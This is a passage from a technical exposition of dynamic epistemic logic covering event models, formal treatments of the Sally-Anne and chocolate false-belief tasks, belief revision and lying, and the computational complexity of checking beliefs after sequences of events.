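After n delivered messages, the chain has n + 2 worlds, and the only one where d is false is n + 1 links away from the actual world. A formula with n nested K operators reaches at most n links, so any such formula that ends in d, for example K_i K_j K_i d after three messages, is true whichever general each K refers to. In this sense, the generals have shared knowledge of d to depth n. A formula with n + 1 operators is false if its generals are in the same order as the links, because it then reaches the world where d is false. For example, after one message, j knows d but i doesn't know that j knows.

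But d never becomes common knowledge. Capture has no precondition, so each update copies all the old worlds, including the one where d is false. Each message puts that world further from the actual one but never removes it. If i could announce his decision publicly at the start, the announcement would remove that world immediately.

Each message adds only one world here because it can be delivered in only one world. Other events can double the number of worlds each time they occur, which can make the models too large to check in practice.

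### Where event models go wrong

To write an event model, a modeller has to decide how many events to include, which of them each agent can tell apart, and whether any of them change the facts.

An event model should include an event that never occurred if somebody thinks it may have occurred, or thinks that somebody else may think so. A common mistake is to include only the event that happened. If the generals' event model has no capture event, the first update leaves a single world, where d is true. One message then gives them common knowledge of d, and the problem disappears. Extra events do less harm, because their preconditions often rule them out, but they can enlarge the model.

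According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agents' relations are the difficult part. A modeller who can distinguish two events can easily let the agents distinguish them too, even when they shouldn't be able to. For example, suppose a blindfolded woman flips a light switch without knowing whether the light is on. With the postconditions used here, flipping the switch requires two events, one that turns the light off if it is on and one that turns it on if it is off. If the model lets her tell these events apart, she will know after flipping the switch whether the light is on, despite the blindfold. Adding an arrow in each direction between the events fixes this. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* avoids the problem with a more general kind of postcondition that can set a fact to the opposite of its old value, so that a single event is enough.

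Modellers can confuse preconditions with postconditions when events change facts. Seeing that a coin shows heads requires the precondition h and does not change the coin. Flipping a coin requires postconditions. De Haan and van de Pol model Ayla's coin toss with two events that have no preconditions, one making h true and the other making it false. Using the first event to model Ayla looking at the coin would turn the coin to heads if it showed tails. The opposite mistake is to give the event of moving a marble to a box the precondition "the marble is in the box". This precondition is false while the marble is in the basket, so the update is undefined and the model cannot represent the move.

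## Modelling false beliefs: the Sally-Anne and chocolate tasks

A small model can reproduce Sally's false belief because the belief comes from one event, Anne moving the marble. Let "basket" mean that the marble is in the basket, and "box" that it is in the box. Before the move there is a single world, w, where basket is true, and both girls consider only w possible. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander (2014) models the move with two events, the actual one, in which Anne moves the marble, and one in which nothing happens. Sally thinks the second is occurring.

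| Event | Postcondition | Anne's arrow | Sally's arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| move (actual) | basket becomes false, box becomes true | move→move | move→nothing |
| nothing | none | nothing→nothing | nothing→nothing |

Neither event has a precondition, so both can happen in w, and the product update gives two worlds:

| World | Fact | Anne considers possible | Sally considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
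| (w, move), actual | box | (w, move) | (w, nothing) |
| (w, nothing) | basket | (w, nothing) | (w, nothing) |

The test question becomes the formula B_S basket, where S stands for Sally and A for Anne. From the actual world Sally considers only (w, nothing) possible, and basket is true there, so the formula is true and the right answer is "in the basket". The model also covers beliefs about beliefs, which the test leaves out. The formula B_A B_S basket is true, so Anne is aware of Sally's mistake. B_S B_A basket is also true, so Sally is wrong about Anne's belief as well as about the marble.

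Bolander's full version has three more steps, in which Sally puts the marble in the basket, leaves the room and comes back. Each is a single event that both girls observe.

### An event model that contains the answer

Bolander's first version gives the wrong result if Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble that Sally put in the basket. In this version, a basic fact records whether Sally is in the room. Her departure makes it false and her return makes it true again, but nothing else depends on it. Removing both steps therefore doesn't change the final model, in which Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, although she has just seen Anne take it out.

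Sally's false belief comes from her arrow from "move" to "nothing", which the modeller drew because he knew from the story that she was away. He had already worked out who would miss the event, which is most of what the test is supposed to measure, and the product update only computed the rest.

Bolander wants the formalism to do this part too, because his aim is a reasoning engine for robots and other artificial agents. (He leaves open whether people reason this way.) He sets two criteria for a good formalisation:

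- **Robustness.** It should handle as many false-belief tasks as possible, with no fixed limit on the order of the beliefs. Of the six earlier formalisations and programs he lists, four stop at first or second order.
- **Faithfulness.** Each action in the story should correspond in a natural way to an action in the formalism, and finding that action should not take ingenuity. Bolander (2016), in a talk also titled *Seeing is Believing*, added that the formalisation should consist of these actions and nothing else.

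The hand-drawn event model is not faithful. The story has a step in which Anne moves the marble, but that step doesn't mention Sally.

### Arrows that depend on who is watching

Bolander's remedy has two parts. He adds basic facts of the form "i sees j", which are true when agent i is observing what agent j does. He then attaches a condition to each arrow in the event model, and calls the result an edge-conditioned event model. Anne's move now looks like this:

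| Arrow | Condition |
|---|---|
| Anne: move→move | always |
| Sally: move→move | Sally sees Anne |
| Sally: move→nothing | Sally does not see Anne |
| Both: nothing→nothing | always |

Only the clause of the product update that defines the relations has to change. Agent a considers (v, f) possible from (w, e) if she considered v possible from w and the condition on her arrow from e to f is true at w. Because the condition is evaluated at w, the same event can look different to an agent in different worlds.

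Two general-purpose actions then cover the whole story. In do(i, φ), agent i makes φ true. Everyone who sees i notices, and everyone else thinks that nothing has happened. In oc(φ), short for "observability change", some agents start or stop seeing others. The agents whose own view changes notice this, and so does anyone who sees one of them. The Sally-Anne task becomes:

1. do(Sally, basket)
2. oc(Sally and Anne stop seeing each other)
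3. do(Anne, box and not basket)
4. oc(Sally and Anne see each other again)

Without steps 2 and 4, Sally sees Anne throughout and correctly believes that the marble is in the box. The modeller still has to know that leaving a room means no longer seeing the people in it, so a program couldn't yet derive the four actions from the story alone. But the modeller now records this information in the step it concerns, where Sally leaves.

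Edge-conditioned models can also be much smaller. An ordinary event model needs a separate copy of the action for every possible set of onlookers, plus the event in which nothing happens. According to Bolander, that makes 2^(n−1) + 1 events for n agents, or 513 for ten agents, while his version always needs two. A successor, *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (2025), applies the idea to attention and lets the conditions depend on more than the world where an arrow starts.

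### The chocolate task

The chocolate task is a second-order test. John and Mary are in a room with a bar of chocolate. John puts the chocolate in a drawer and leaves. Mary then moves it to a box, not noticing that John is watching through the window. Where does Mary believe that John believes the chocolate is? The answer is "in the drawer", because she doesn't know that he saw her move it.

In Bolander's language, the actions are do(John, drawer), oc(John and Mary stop seeing each other), oc(John sees Mary) and do(Mary, box and not drawer). Just before the last action, the model has two worlds. In w1, the actual world, John sees Mary. In w2 he doesn't. The chocolate is in the drawer in both. John knows which world he is in, but Mary considers only w2 possible, whichever world is actual. At this point, her only false belief is that John doesn't see her.

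Mary's move again has the events "move" and "nothing", which gives four world-event pairs. No chain of arrows leads from the actual world to (w1, nothing), so that pair can't affect any answer. The other three are:

| World | John sees Mary | Chocolate | John considers possible | Mary considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 = (w1, move), actual | yes | box | u1 | u2 |
| u2 = (w2, move) | no | box | u3 | u2 |
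| u3 = (w2, nothing) | no | drawer | u3 | u3 |

John's column shows the effect of the conditions. At w1, "John sees Mary" is true, so his arrow from "move" leads back to "move" and he considers only u1 possible. At w2, it is false, so his arrow leads to "nothing" and he considers only u3 possible.

The question is whether B_M B_J drawer is true at u1, where M is Mary and J is John. Mary's arrow leads from u1 to u2, and John's leads from u2 to u3, where the chocolate is in the drawer. The formula is therefore true, although John believes that the chocolate is in the box. The third-order question of where John thinks Mary thinks he thinks the chocolate is can be answered without new modelling. John's arrow leads from u1 back to u1, Mary's leads from there to u2, and John's leads from u2 to u3, so the answer is again the drawer. Bolander takes this as a sign that the method is robust, but he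 left a proof that it works for tasks of every order to later work.

He did prove that no ordinary event model with two events can turn the two-world model into this one. Suppose there were such a model. The chocolate was in the drawer before and is in the box in both u1 and u2, so both worlds must come from an event that moves it. It is still in the drawer in u3, so u3 must come from the other event. That leaves one event, e, for both u1 and u2, so u1 is (w1, e) and u2 is (w2, e). John considers u1 possible from u1, so there must be an arrow for him from e to e. But he also considers w2 possible from w2, so this arrow makes u2 possible for him from u2. In u2 he would then think that the chocolate might be in the box, and the model would misrepresent what Mary thinks he believes.

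Three ordinary events are enough to model the chocolate task. In the first, the chocolate moves and John sees it. In the second, which is what Mary imagines, the chocolate moves and John misses it. In the third, nothing happens. But this event model has exactly the same arrows as the finished epistemic model, so a modeller must already have solved the task to write it down.

### Sally looks in the basket

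When Sally comes back, she sees Anne but doesn't check on her marble. If she does look in the basket, the basic product update fails. The event is that both girls see that the basket is empty, so its precondition is "not basket". The update deletes (w, nothing), the only world Sally considered possible, so she then believes everything, like Blair when she heard the truth about Ayla's belief.

This happens whenever someone with a false belief observes the fact in question. It is a serious gap because people normally correct false beliefs by looking. The KD45 conditions guarantee consistency in the model before the update but not after it.

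One solution is to let agents reject news that contradicts what they believe. Van Ditmarsch (2011) wrote event models for these sceptical agents in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*. Scepticism makes more sense for hearsay than for observation, because a sceptical Sally would still believe her marble was in the basket after seeing that the basket was empty.

Plausibility models rank the worlds for each agent, which lets an agent change her mind. She believes what is true in the most plausible worlds and knows what is true in all the worlds she can't rule out. Event models rank events in the same way. After an update, an agent ranks the new world-event pairs by the plausibility of their events and uses the old ranking of the worlds only to break ties, so new information takes priority over earlier beliefs.

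In Sally's case, she can't rule out that Anne moves the marble while she is away, but she finds it more plausible that nothing happens:

| Stage | Worlds Sally can't rule out, most plausible first | Where she believes the marble is |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | basket | basket |
| After the move | basket, box | basket |
| After she finds the basket empty | box | box |

In the first two rows, the answer to the test question is the same as before. In the third, the update again deletes the world with the marble in the basket, but another world now remains and becomes the most plausible. This works in general because an agent in a plausibility model never rules out the actual world, and accurate information can't delete it, so at least one world always remains. In the earlier model, Sally had ruled out the actual world, and no later event could bring it back.

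*Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of less conclusive news. Alice believes that she locked her office door until Bob tells her it was open. Bob could be mistaken, so the update deletes no worlds. It has two events, one for each state of the door, and ranks the open-door event higher because Alice trusts Bob. The tie-breaking rule then puts the world with the open door first, and Alice changes her mind.

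Belardinelli and Zhang also found a case that this method can't handle. If Bob says only that the door *might* be open, Alice should stop believing that it was closed without starting to believe that it was open. This requires the two worlds to be equally plausible to her, but the update rule can make worlds equally plausible only if they already were. It can only swap Alice's two worlds or keep their order, so she ends up believing either that the door was open or that it was closed.

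Their alternative uses no rankings. When somebody announces that φ might be false, each agent who believes φ gains arrows to worlds where φ is false, and nothing changes for the others. This works on ordinary epistemic models with no conditions on the relations, so it can also represent people who are wrong about their own beliefs. Belardinelli and Zhang's example is an employer who sincerely claims to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. Plausibility models cannot represent such people, because in these models anyone who believes something also believes that she believes it.

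### Lies

Anne could also mislead Sally by lying, without touching the marble. Van Ditmarsch defines a lie by what the speaker believes, so an honest mistake counts as truthful. An announcement of φ is truthful if the speaker believes φ, a lie if she believes ¬φ, and a bluff if she believes neither.

All three have the same effect on a hearer who trusts the speaker. The hearer loses her arrows to every world where the speaker doesn't believe φ, while the speaker's arrows don't change. For example, only Ayla has seen the coin, which shows heads, and she tells Blair that it shows tails. In w1, the heads world, Ayla believes heads, so Blair loses her arrows to w1 and keeps those to w2. Blair now believes that the coin shows tails and that Ayla believes so too, while Ayla still knows that it shows heads. Deleting worlds, as a public announcement does, couldn't give Blair this false belief, because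 the coin model would still meet the S5 conditions, which rule out false beliefs.

An event model can also represent a lie, using three events in which Ayla tells the truth, bluffs or lies. Ayla can tell the events apart, but all of Blair's arrows lead to the truthful one. Blair's mistake then has the same structure as Sally's, because each of them mistakes one event for another.

A lie that contradicts what the hearer already believes causes the same breakdown as the empty basket. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this with a number riddle, whose players are called Ayla and Blair here. Each is privately told a whole number, and both know that the two numbers are consecutive. Ayla has 2, Blair has 3, and Ayla says, "I know your number." Blair knows that Ayla has 2 or 4. Ayla would be unsure of Blair's number in either case, so a Blair who trusts her is left with no possible worlds. A sceptical Blair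 keeps her view of the facts and can learn from the lie. If Ayla had 4, she would have known that Blair couldn't believe her. If Ayla had 2, she could hope that Blair had 1. Blair would then think that Ayla might have 0 and so know Blair's number. Blair can therefore infer that Ayla probably has 2.

Several standard tests for children depend on lies. In the birthday puppy task, a mother tells her son that she has bought him a toy, although she has really bought him a puppy. He then finds the puppy without her knowing, and the child taking the test has to say what the mother thinks he expects. The boy first believes a lie and then discovers the truth, so a model must represent both lying and belief revision. Bolander's two actions represent neither, and he concluded that tasks like this one require plausibility models. In van Ditmarsch's plausibility models, the hearer considers truth-telling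 more plausible than bluffing, and bluffing more plausible than lying. She therefore believes the speaker at first but can revise that belief later.

### Rival formalisations

Other logicians have tried to improve on these models in different ways. Torben Braüner uses hybrid logic, a modal logic with names for particular points, such as a person or a moment. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Towards a logical formalisation of Theory of Mind*, say his formal proofs identify where a reasoner shifts to another person's perspective. His system also relies on a principle of inertia, by which beliefs persist unless there is a reason to change them. Braüner's approach thus represents the steps someone takes to reach an answer, whereas an epistemic model represents the situation, and whoever checks the formula does the reasoning.

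Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada doubt that people carry anything like an epistemic model in their heads, since such a model has to contain every alternative that anybody considers possible. Their own models are timelines in which each state records only where the objects are and who sees what. To find out where Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is, one goes back from the present to the latest state in which Mary saw John and John saw the chocolate, and takes the chocolate's location in that state. In their version of the task, John peeks after the move, but the latest such state is still the one just before he left, so the answer is the drawer. John's own belief changes to the box as soon as he sees the chocolate there, with no risk of inconsistency.

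They claim that the timelines satisfy both of Bolander's criteria and are closer to human psychology, because they are easy to store and the effort comes when somebody asks a question. They hypothesise that the number of states a person has to go back through might explain why some questions are harder than others, but they don't test this.

This rule is too simple for some cases. If Sally looks into the empty basket but doesn't see the marble itself, she still last saw it in the basket, so the rule implies that she goes on believing it is there. In the coin example, Blair sees Ayla, and Ayla sees that the coin shows heads, so the rule implies that Blair believes that Ayla believes heads, even though Blair doesn't know how the coin landed. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada acknowledge that their assumption about seeing may be a problem for semi-private events of this kind. They leave lies to future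 work.

Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues, in *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (2024), keep ordinary event models but generate them automatically. In the language mA∗, a modeller enters statements such as "Sally observes the move if she is watching", and a fixed procedure turns them into an event model. The original procedure checked who was observing only in the actual world. If Sally secretly watched Anne move the marble, the procedure treated her as an open observer, so in the resulting model Anne believed that Sally knew about the move.

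The new procedure works out the observers separately in each world. It creates one copy of the action for each set of observers, with the precondition that exactly these agents are observing, and adds an event in which nothing happens. For secret watching this gives three events. Bolander showed that an ordinary event model needs the same number, but here the modeller doesn't have to devise them. Buckingham and colleagues therefore claim both robustness and faithfulness. Their language also covers sensing and truthful announcements. One of their examples is a woman who takes a phone call without knowing that the person next to her has bugged her phone. They exclude lies, however, and leave open whether beliefs still meet the KD45 conditions after an update.

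Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024), in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, tackle revision directly, and do so without possible worlds or rankings. They describe a situation by a list of basic facts and two kinds of statement about each agent: whether she has a true belief about p, and whether she has a "mere" belief about p, meaning one that isn't knowledge. The combinations give four attitudes:

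| Attitude to p | True belief about p | Mere belief about p |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, from observation | yes | no |
| Lucky belief | yes | yes |
| False belief | no | yes |
| No belief | no | no |

While Sally can see the marble, she knows where it is. When she leaves, her belief becomes lucky, because it is still true but she can no longer check it. When Anne moves the marble, Sally's belief becomes false. If Sally then looks into the basket, the two entries change to "yes" and "no" and she has knowledge again. Nothing can become inconsistent, because each step only switches entries on a list. The same method covers the second-order versions in which Sally peeks before the move, peeks after it, or peeks and is eventually noticed by Anne.

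Engesser and colleagues designed the formalism for planning, the search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, such as giving one agent a false belief while another stays correctly informed. They proved that planning in this formalism is no harder than classical planning, which doesn't involve agents' beliefs. With unrestricted event models, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

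But they can't express much of what an epistemic model can. They limit beliefs to second order, so they can't represent the third-order question about John and Mary. They also can't describe an Anne who knows that Sally isn't watching but doesn't know what Sally believes. To know that Sally isn't watching, Anne has to know both of Sally's entries in the table, and these also show whether Sally's belief is lucky, false or missing.

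## How hard it is to check a formula after many events

False-belief tasks have so few events that a reader can work out the final model by hand. A general account of this reasoning also has to cover much longer stories. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, therefore defined a problem with no limit on the number of events. They call it Dynamic Belief Update (DBU):

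- **Input:** an epistemic model of the initial situation, a sequence of event models, and a formula made up of basic facts, "not", "and" and belief operators.
- **Question:** is the formula true in the model that results from applying the event models in order?

The Sally-Anne task is a small instance, with one world and one event model. Each event must be possible at its point in the sequence, and if the final model has several designated worlds, the formula must be true at all of them.

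DBU is a special case of checking formulas in the full language of dynamic epistemic logic. That language allows update operators such as [E, e] anywhere in a formula, even inside a belief. For example, B_b[E, e]K_a h means "Blair believes that if event e happened, Ayla would then know that the coin shows heads". DBU formulas contain no update operators, and all the events happen before the check.

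Any method for checking the full language also works for DBU. So if the full language is easy to check under some restriction, DBU is too, and if DBU is hard, so is the full language. But if the full language is hard, DBU isn't necessarily hard, because the hardness proof may depend on formulas that DBU doesn't allow.

### A billion worlds from thirty events

The product update pairs every world with every event, so an event model with e events can multiply the number of worlds by e. After u such updates, there can be e^u times as many worlds as at the start. For example, 30 updates with two events each can turn a single world into 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, worlds.

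A simple story reaches this limit. Ayla tosses 30 coins one after another and sees how each one lands, while Blair sees only that she is tossing coins. Each toss is an event model with two events without preconditions, one that makes the coin show heads and one that makes it show tails. The input is short, with one world and 60 events, but the final model has 2^30 worlds, one for every pattern of heads and tails. No two worlds have the same facts, so none is redundant. Blair can't tell any of them apart, so her relation alone contains 2^60 pairs of worlds, or about 10^18.

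In other long stories, most of the worlds are irrelevant. If Anne moves the marble 30 times while Sally is away, the product update again produces 2^30 worlds, but only two of them affect what anyone believes, because no chain of arrows leads from the actual world to any of the others. One of the two is the actual world, which is the only one Anne considers possible. The other is the world where nothing happened on any of the 30 occasions, which is the only one Sally considers possible.

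The obvious way to solve DBU is to build the final model and then label its worlds. Labelling takes polynomial time in the size of the model, but the model itself can be exponentially larger than the input. Rewriting the formula to apply to the initial model doesn't avoid the problem, because the rule for K produces a separate statement for every event the agent thinks may be happening. After the 30 coin tosses, a single K for Blair becomes about a billion statements. Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, point out that this method therefore shows only that exponential time is enough to solve DBU.

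### Checking one world at a time

Aucher and Schwarzentruber found a method that needs much less memory. A world in the final model is just a starting world followed by one event from each event model, such as (w, e1, e2, e3). Their algorithm stores this path instead of the whole model. To decide whether a formula is true at the end of a path, it does the following:

- **A basic fact:** look it up in the starting world.
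- **"Not" and "and":** check the parts and combine the answers.
- **B_a φ:** go through the paths that agent a considers possible, one at a time. To construct such a path, take a world v that she considers possible from w, then an event f1 that she thinks may be happening when e1 happens, and so on. Check each event's precondition before adding it. When the path is complete, check φ there. If φ is false, B_a φ is false. If φ is true, erase the path and try the next one. If no path makes φ false, B_a φ is true.
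- **[E, e]φ:** check the precondition of e. If it is false, the formula counts as true. Otherwise add e to the path and check φ.

A check may require further checks, for example of a precondition, but each has a smaller input than the check that required it. The number of unfinished checks therefore never exceeds the size of the original input, and each check stores only a few paths. In the coin story, a path has 31 entries. For a formula with two nested belief operators, the algorithm stores the actual path and one alternative for each operator, or 93 entries in total.

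Aucher and Schwarzentruber's event models don't change facts, so van de Pol and colleagues had to adapt the algorithm for DBU. Only the rule for basic facts needs to change. The original rule checks the fact in the starting world. The new rule searches back along the path for the last event that made the fact true or false, and checks the starting world only if there is no such event. For example, to find out whether the seventh coin shows heads, the algorithm checks the seventh event. When there are several designated worlds, the algorithm runs once for each.

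This puts both DBU and the full language in PSPACE, but the algorithm can be extremely slow. A single belief operator may require checking a billion paths, and because the algorithm erases its results, it may have to repeat those checks for every path of an outer operator. If neither Ayla nor Blair could see the coins, a formula with two nested operators might take 2^60 checks. Labelling avoids the repetition by storing an answer for each of the billion worlds.

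### Why a fast method is unlikely

The coin story gives one reason to doubt that DBU has a fast algorithm. A list of constraints on the coins might include "coin 3 or coin 8 shows heads" and "coin 8 or coin 12 shows tails". Blair considers every pattern possible, so the formula "Blair considers it possible that the coins meet all the constraints" is true exactly when some pattern meets them all. Deciding whether such a pattern exists is the satisfiability problem for propositional logic (SAT), which is NP-complete, so DBU is NP-hard.

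Proving that DBU is PSPACE-hard requires a problem in which choices alternate, as in a board game. The standard one is deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, which is PSPACE-complete. In these formulas, each true-or-false variable is introduced by "there is" or "for all". "There is an x1 such that for all x2, x1 or x2" is true, because making x1 true satisfies "x1 or x2" whatever x2 is. "For all x1 and for all x2, x1 or x2" is false, because both variables may be false.

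Aucher and Schwarzentruber used these formulas to prove that checking the full language is PSPACE-hard, even with one agent. Their proof represents "for all" with an update operator meaning that a statement is true after both of two possible events, and "there is" with one meaning that it is true after at least one of them. DBU formulas can't contain either operator, so this proof doesn't show that DBU is hard.

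Van de Pol and colleagues solved this by representing "for all" and "there is" with belief operators. Their translation uses one agent for each variable, an extra agent a, and a single basic fact y:

| In the quantified formula | In the DBU problem |
|---|---|
| Variable x_i | Agent i |
| A choice of truth values | A group of worlds that agent a can't tell apart |
| "x_i is true" | "a considers it possible that i considers y possible" |
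| "There is an x_i such that..." | "i considers it possible that..." |
| "For all x_i..." | "i believes that..." |

The initial model contains one group, in which every variable is true. The group has a base world and one world for each variable. Agent i can't tell the world for x_i from a partner world outside the group, and y is true only in these partner worlds. With m variables, the initial model has 2m + 1 worlds.

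Each variable x_i then has its own event model, with two events that every agent except i can tell apart. The designated event has no precondition, so it copies the whole model. The other event requires that agent i knows whether y is true. This fails only at the worlds that stand for x_i and at their partners, so the event copies every other world. In the groups it copies, x_i is false and the other variables keep their values.

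With two variables, the final model has four groups. The table lists their base worlds, using van de Pol and colleagues' labels:

| Base world | x1 | x2 | Agent 1 considers possible | Agent 2 considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w0, actual | true | true | w0, w3 | w0, w5 |
| w3 | false | true | w0, w3 | w3, w7 |
| w5 | true | false | w5, w7 | w0, w5 |
| w7 | false | false | w5, w7 | w3, w7 |

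Agent 1 can't tell apart two base worlds that differ only in x1, and agent 2 can't tell apart two that differ only in x2. A step along agent i's relation therefore either keeps or switches the value of x_i.

"There is an x1 such that for all x2, x1 or x2" becomes "agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 believes that x1 or x2". In w0, agent 1 considers w0 and w3 possible, so the formula is true if agent 2 has this belief in at least one of them. In w0, agent 2 considers w0 and w5 possible. At least one variable is true in each of these two worlds, so agent 2 has the belief and the formula is true.

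The formula "for all x1 and for all x2, x1 or x2" translates to "agent 1 believes that agent 2 believes that x1 or x2". For the translation to be true, agent 2 must now believe "x1 or x2" in w3 as well. But in w3, agent 2 considers w7 possible, where both variables are false. The translation is therefore false, like the original formula.

The translation is quick to write down. For a quantified formula with 30 variables, it consists of an initial model with 61 worlds, 30 event models with two events each, and a belief formula not much longer than the original. The final model would have about 33 billion worlds, but the translation doesn't include it. DBU is therefore PSPACE-hard and, given the memory-saving algorithm, PSPACE-complete.

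All the models in the proof are single-pointed and meet the S5 conditions, so the hardness doesn't depend on false beliefs or on uncertainty about which world is actual. The hardness result also holds for KD45 models, since every S5 relation meets the KD45 conditions. The number of agents and the modal depth of the formula both increase with the number of variables, so the proof doesn't show whether the problem stays hard when either one is fixed.

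### How few agents are enough

De Haan and van de Pol showed that two agents are enough for PSPACE-hardness on S5 models. With one agent, the difficulty depends on whether events can change facts and whether there can be several designated worlds or events. They classified the full language. The DBU column in the table below follows from their proofs, though the result is different in the two rows for one agent and several designated points.

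| Agents | Designated worlds and events | Postconditions | Full language | DBU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one of each | no | in P | in P |
| 1 | one of each | yes | Δ₂ᵖ-hard | Δ₂ᵖ-hard |
| 1 | several allowed | no | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete |
| 1 | several allowed | yes | PSPACE-complete | at least Δ₂ᵖ-hard |
| 2 or more | one or several | no or yes | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

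The case in P is easy because the model never has to grow. With only one agent, all that matters is which worlds she considers possible from the actual one. An update may make several copies of a world, but without postconditions the copies have the same facts, and there is no second agent whose knowledge could differ between them. The algorithm can therefore merge the copies, so an update only removes worlds where none of the events the agent considers possible could have happened. In the full language, preconditions can contain further updates, and a naive check could repeat the same work exponentially many times. De Haan and van de Pol prevent this by storing each answer in a table.

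Postconditions make the one-agent problem harder because different facts can then be true in copies of the same world, as in the coin story. Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can solve any SAT problem in a single step. The class contains NP and lies within PSPACE.

De Haan and van de Pol's proof for this case uses a question that can be put in terms of coins. If all patterns of heads (H) and tails (T) are listed alphabetically, does the last coin show heads in the first pattern that meets a given set of constraints? For example, with two coins and the constraint "not both heads", the first suitable pattern is HT, so the answer is no.

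A sequence of updates can find this pattern. The first few updates create a world for each pattern and keep the actual world separate as a marker. One more update then follows for each coin. If the agent considers possible a suitable pattern in which that coin shows heads, the update turns the coin to heads in all the pattern worlds. Otherwise it turns the coin to tails in all of them. In the example, HT is suitable, so the first coin becomes heads everywhere and only the patterns HH and HT remain. HH isn't suitable, so the second coin becomes tails everywhere and only HT remains. The final formula is "the agent considers it possible that the last coin shows heads". All the updates come before this formula, so the result applies to DBU as well as to the full language. De Haan and van de Pol left open whether the problem is even harder.

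Allowing several designated events makes a bigger difference in the full language than in DBU. In their proof, De Haan and van de Pol again use groups of worlds to represent truth values. Each variable has two designated events, one that leaves the group unchanged and one that removes the world standing for that variable. Like Aucher and Schwarzentruber, they then alternate between operators that require a formula to hold after every designated event and operators that require it to hold after at least one.

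In DBU, however, the formula has to be true at every designated world of the final model. This corresponds to using "for all" every time, so the alternation is lost. To show that the answer to such a DBU problem is "no", one only has to name a designated starting world and a designated event for each update that together lead to a world where the formula is false. This leaves a single-pointed problem, which is easy to check with one agent and no postconditions. The DBU problem is therefore in coNP, the class of problems for which a "no" is easy to check given the right evidence. It is also coNP-complete, because using "for all" throughout De Haan and van de Pol's construction gives a test of whether a propositional formula is true under every choice of truth values. Unless coNP and PSPACE are the same class, which few complexity theorists believe, this case of DBU is easier than the corresponding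 case of the full language.

With postconditions, DBU is at least as hard as in the single-pointed case, because it allows models with one designated world as well as models with several. The proofs don't determine whether it is PSPACE-hard.

A second agent removes these differences. Two worlds with the same facts can now differ in what the other agent knows, as in the four-world model in which Blair isn't sure whether Ayla looked at the coin, so the algorithm can no longer merge worlds just because their facts match. De Haan and van de Pol use this to replace the many agents in the earlier proof with two. They represent each variable by a chain of worlds whose links alternate between the two agents, with a different length for each variable. Three basic facts are enough to mark where the chains begin and end. A second set of chains records which variables already have a value. This proof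 applies to DBU because all the models are single-pointed, there are no postconditions, and all the updates come first.

DBU is PSPACE-hard even when the only events are semi-private announcements, such as Ayla looking at the coin while Blair watches her. Van de Pol showed this in her thesis, but her proof needed an unlimited number of agents. De Haan and van de Pol later proved it with only two agents and three basic facts by replacing each complicated update with three semi-private announcements.

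The hardness depends on which statements the agents learn. When Blair sees Ayla look at a coin, the two statements are "heads" and "tails". They can't both be true, so each world has at most one copy after the update and the model doesn't grow. De Haan and van de Pol's announcements use pairs of statements that can be true together, and a world where both are true gets two copies. If the preconditions in every event model are mutually exclusive, the final model is never larger than the initial one, and DBU can be solved in polynomial time.

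De Haan and van de Pol also ask whether the one-agent case stays easy in KD45 models, and how hard checking is in those models when all updates are fully private announcements. The second question is especially relevant to false-belief tasks, in which someone typically misses an event without suspecting anything. Later work has mostly looked at other features. Bolander and Lequen completed a classification of DBU by characteristics such as the number of events and the size of their preconditions. *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) studies a related problem in which each agent's beliefs come from a list of explicit beliefs, a more compact description than a set of worlds. Checking is still PSPACE-complete when agents can privately add beliefs to their lists.

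### Why public announcements are easier

If all the events are public announcements, checking takes polynomial time with any number of agents. An announcement deletes worlds and never copies them, so no later model is larger than the first. An algorithm can solve DBU by labelling the initial model to find where the first announced statement is true, deleting the other worlds, and repeating this for each announcement. This takes one round of labelling per announcement, plus one for the final formula.

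Model checking for the full language with public announcements is also in P. In this language, an announcement may appear inside a belief, as in "Blair believes that after the announcement of φ, Ayla will know ψ". The worlds left after the announcement are the same whichever world the check started from, so the algorithm can compute the smaller model once and use it for all the worlds Blair considers possible.

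These bounds are relative to the size of the input, which includes the initial model. In a muddy-children puzzle with 30 children, the initial model has more than a billion worlds. The announcements don't add any, but a program that lists every world still has to process them all. Symbolic methods use more compact descriptions, and *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (2025) compares several of them.

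### When the model or the plan is unknown

DBU supplies both the initial situation and the events. Leaving out either one gives a different and often harder problem.

In the satisfiability problem for dynamic epistemic logic, only the formula is given, and the task is to decide whether it is true in at least one situation. Aucher and Schwarzentruber compared this with model checking:

| Language | Checking a formula in a given model | Deciding whether any model makes it true |
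|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or belief, no updates | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| With public announcements | in P | PSPACE-complete |
| Full language with event models | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

A problem is in NEXPTIME if a "yes" answer can be checked in exponential time given the right evidence, which may itself be exponentially long. Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved that checking a formula after many events is NEXPTIME-hard by translating a tiling puzzle into it. The puzzle asks whether coloured tiles can cover a square grid so that neighbouring edges match, and a short formula can describe a grid with exponentially many squares. The result requires update operators that cover several alternative events. Complexity theorists have proved that NEXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but they only believe this of PSPACE-complete problems.

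The input to a planning problem consists of an initial situation, a set of available actions and a goal, such as "Blair knows that the coin shows heads and Ayla doesn't know that Blair knows", but not a sequence of events. *DELPHIC* (2023) defines a plan as a finite sequence of these actions that can occur in order and ends in a situation where the goal is true. Bolander and Lequen describe DBU as plan verification because it checks one proposed plan. The plan existence problem is to decide whether a plan exists.

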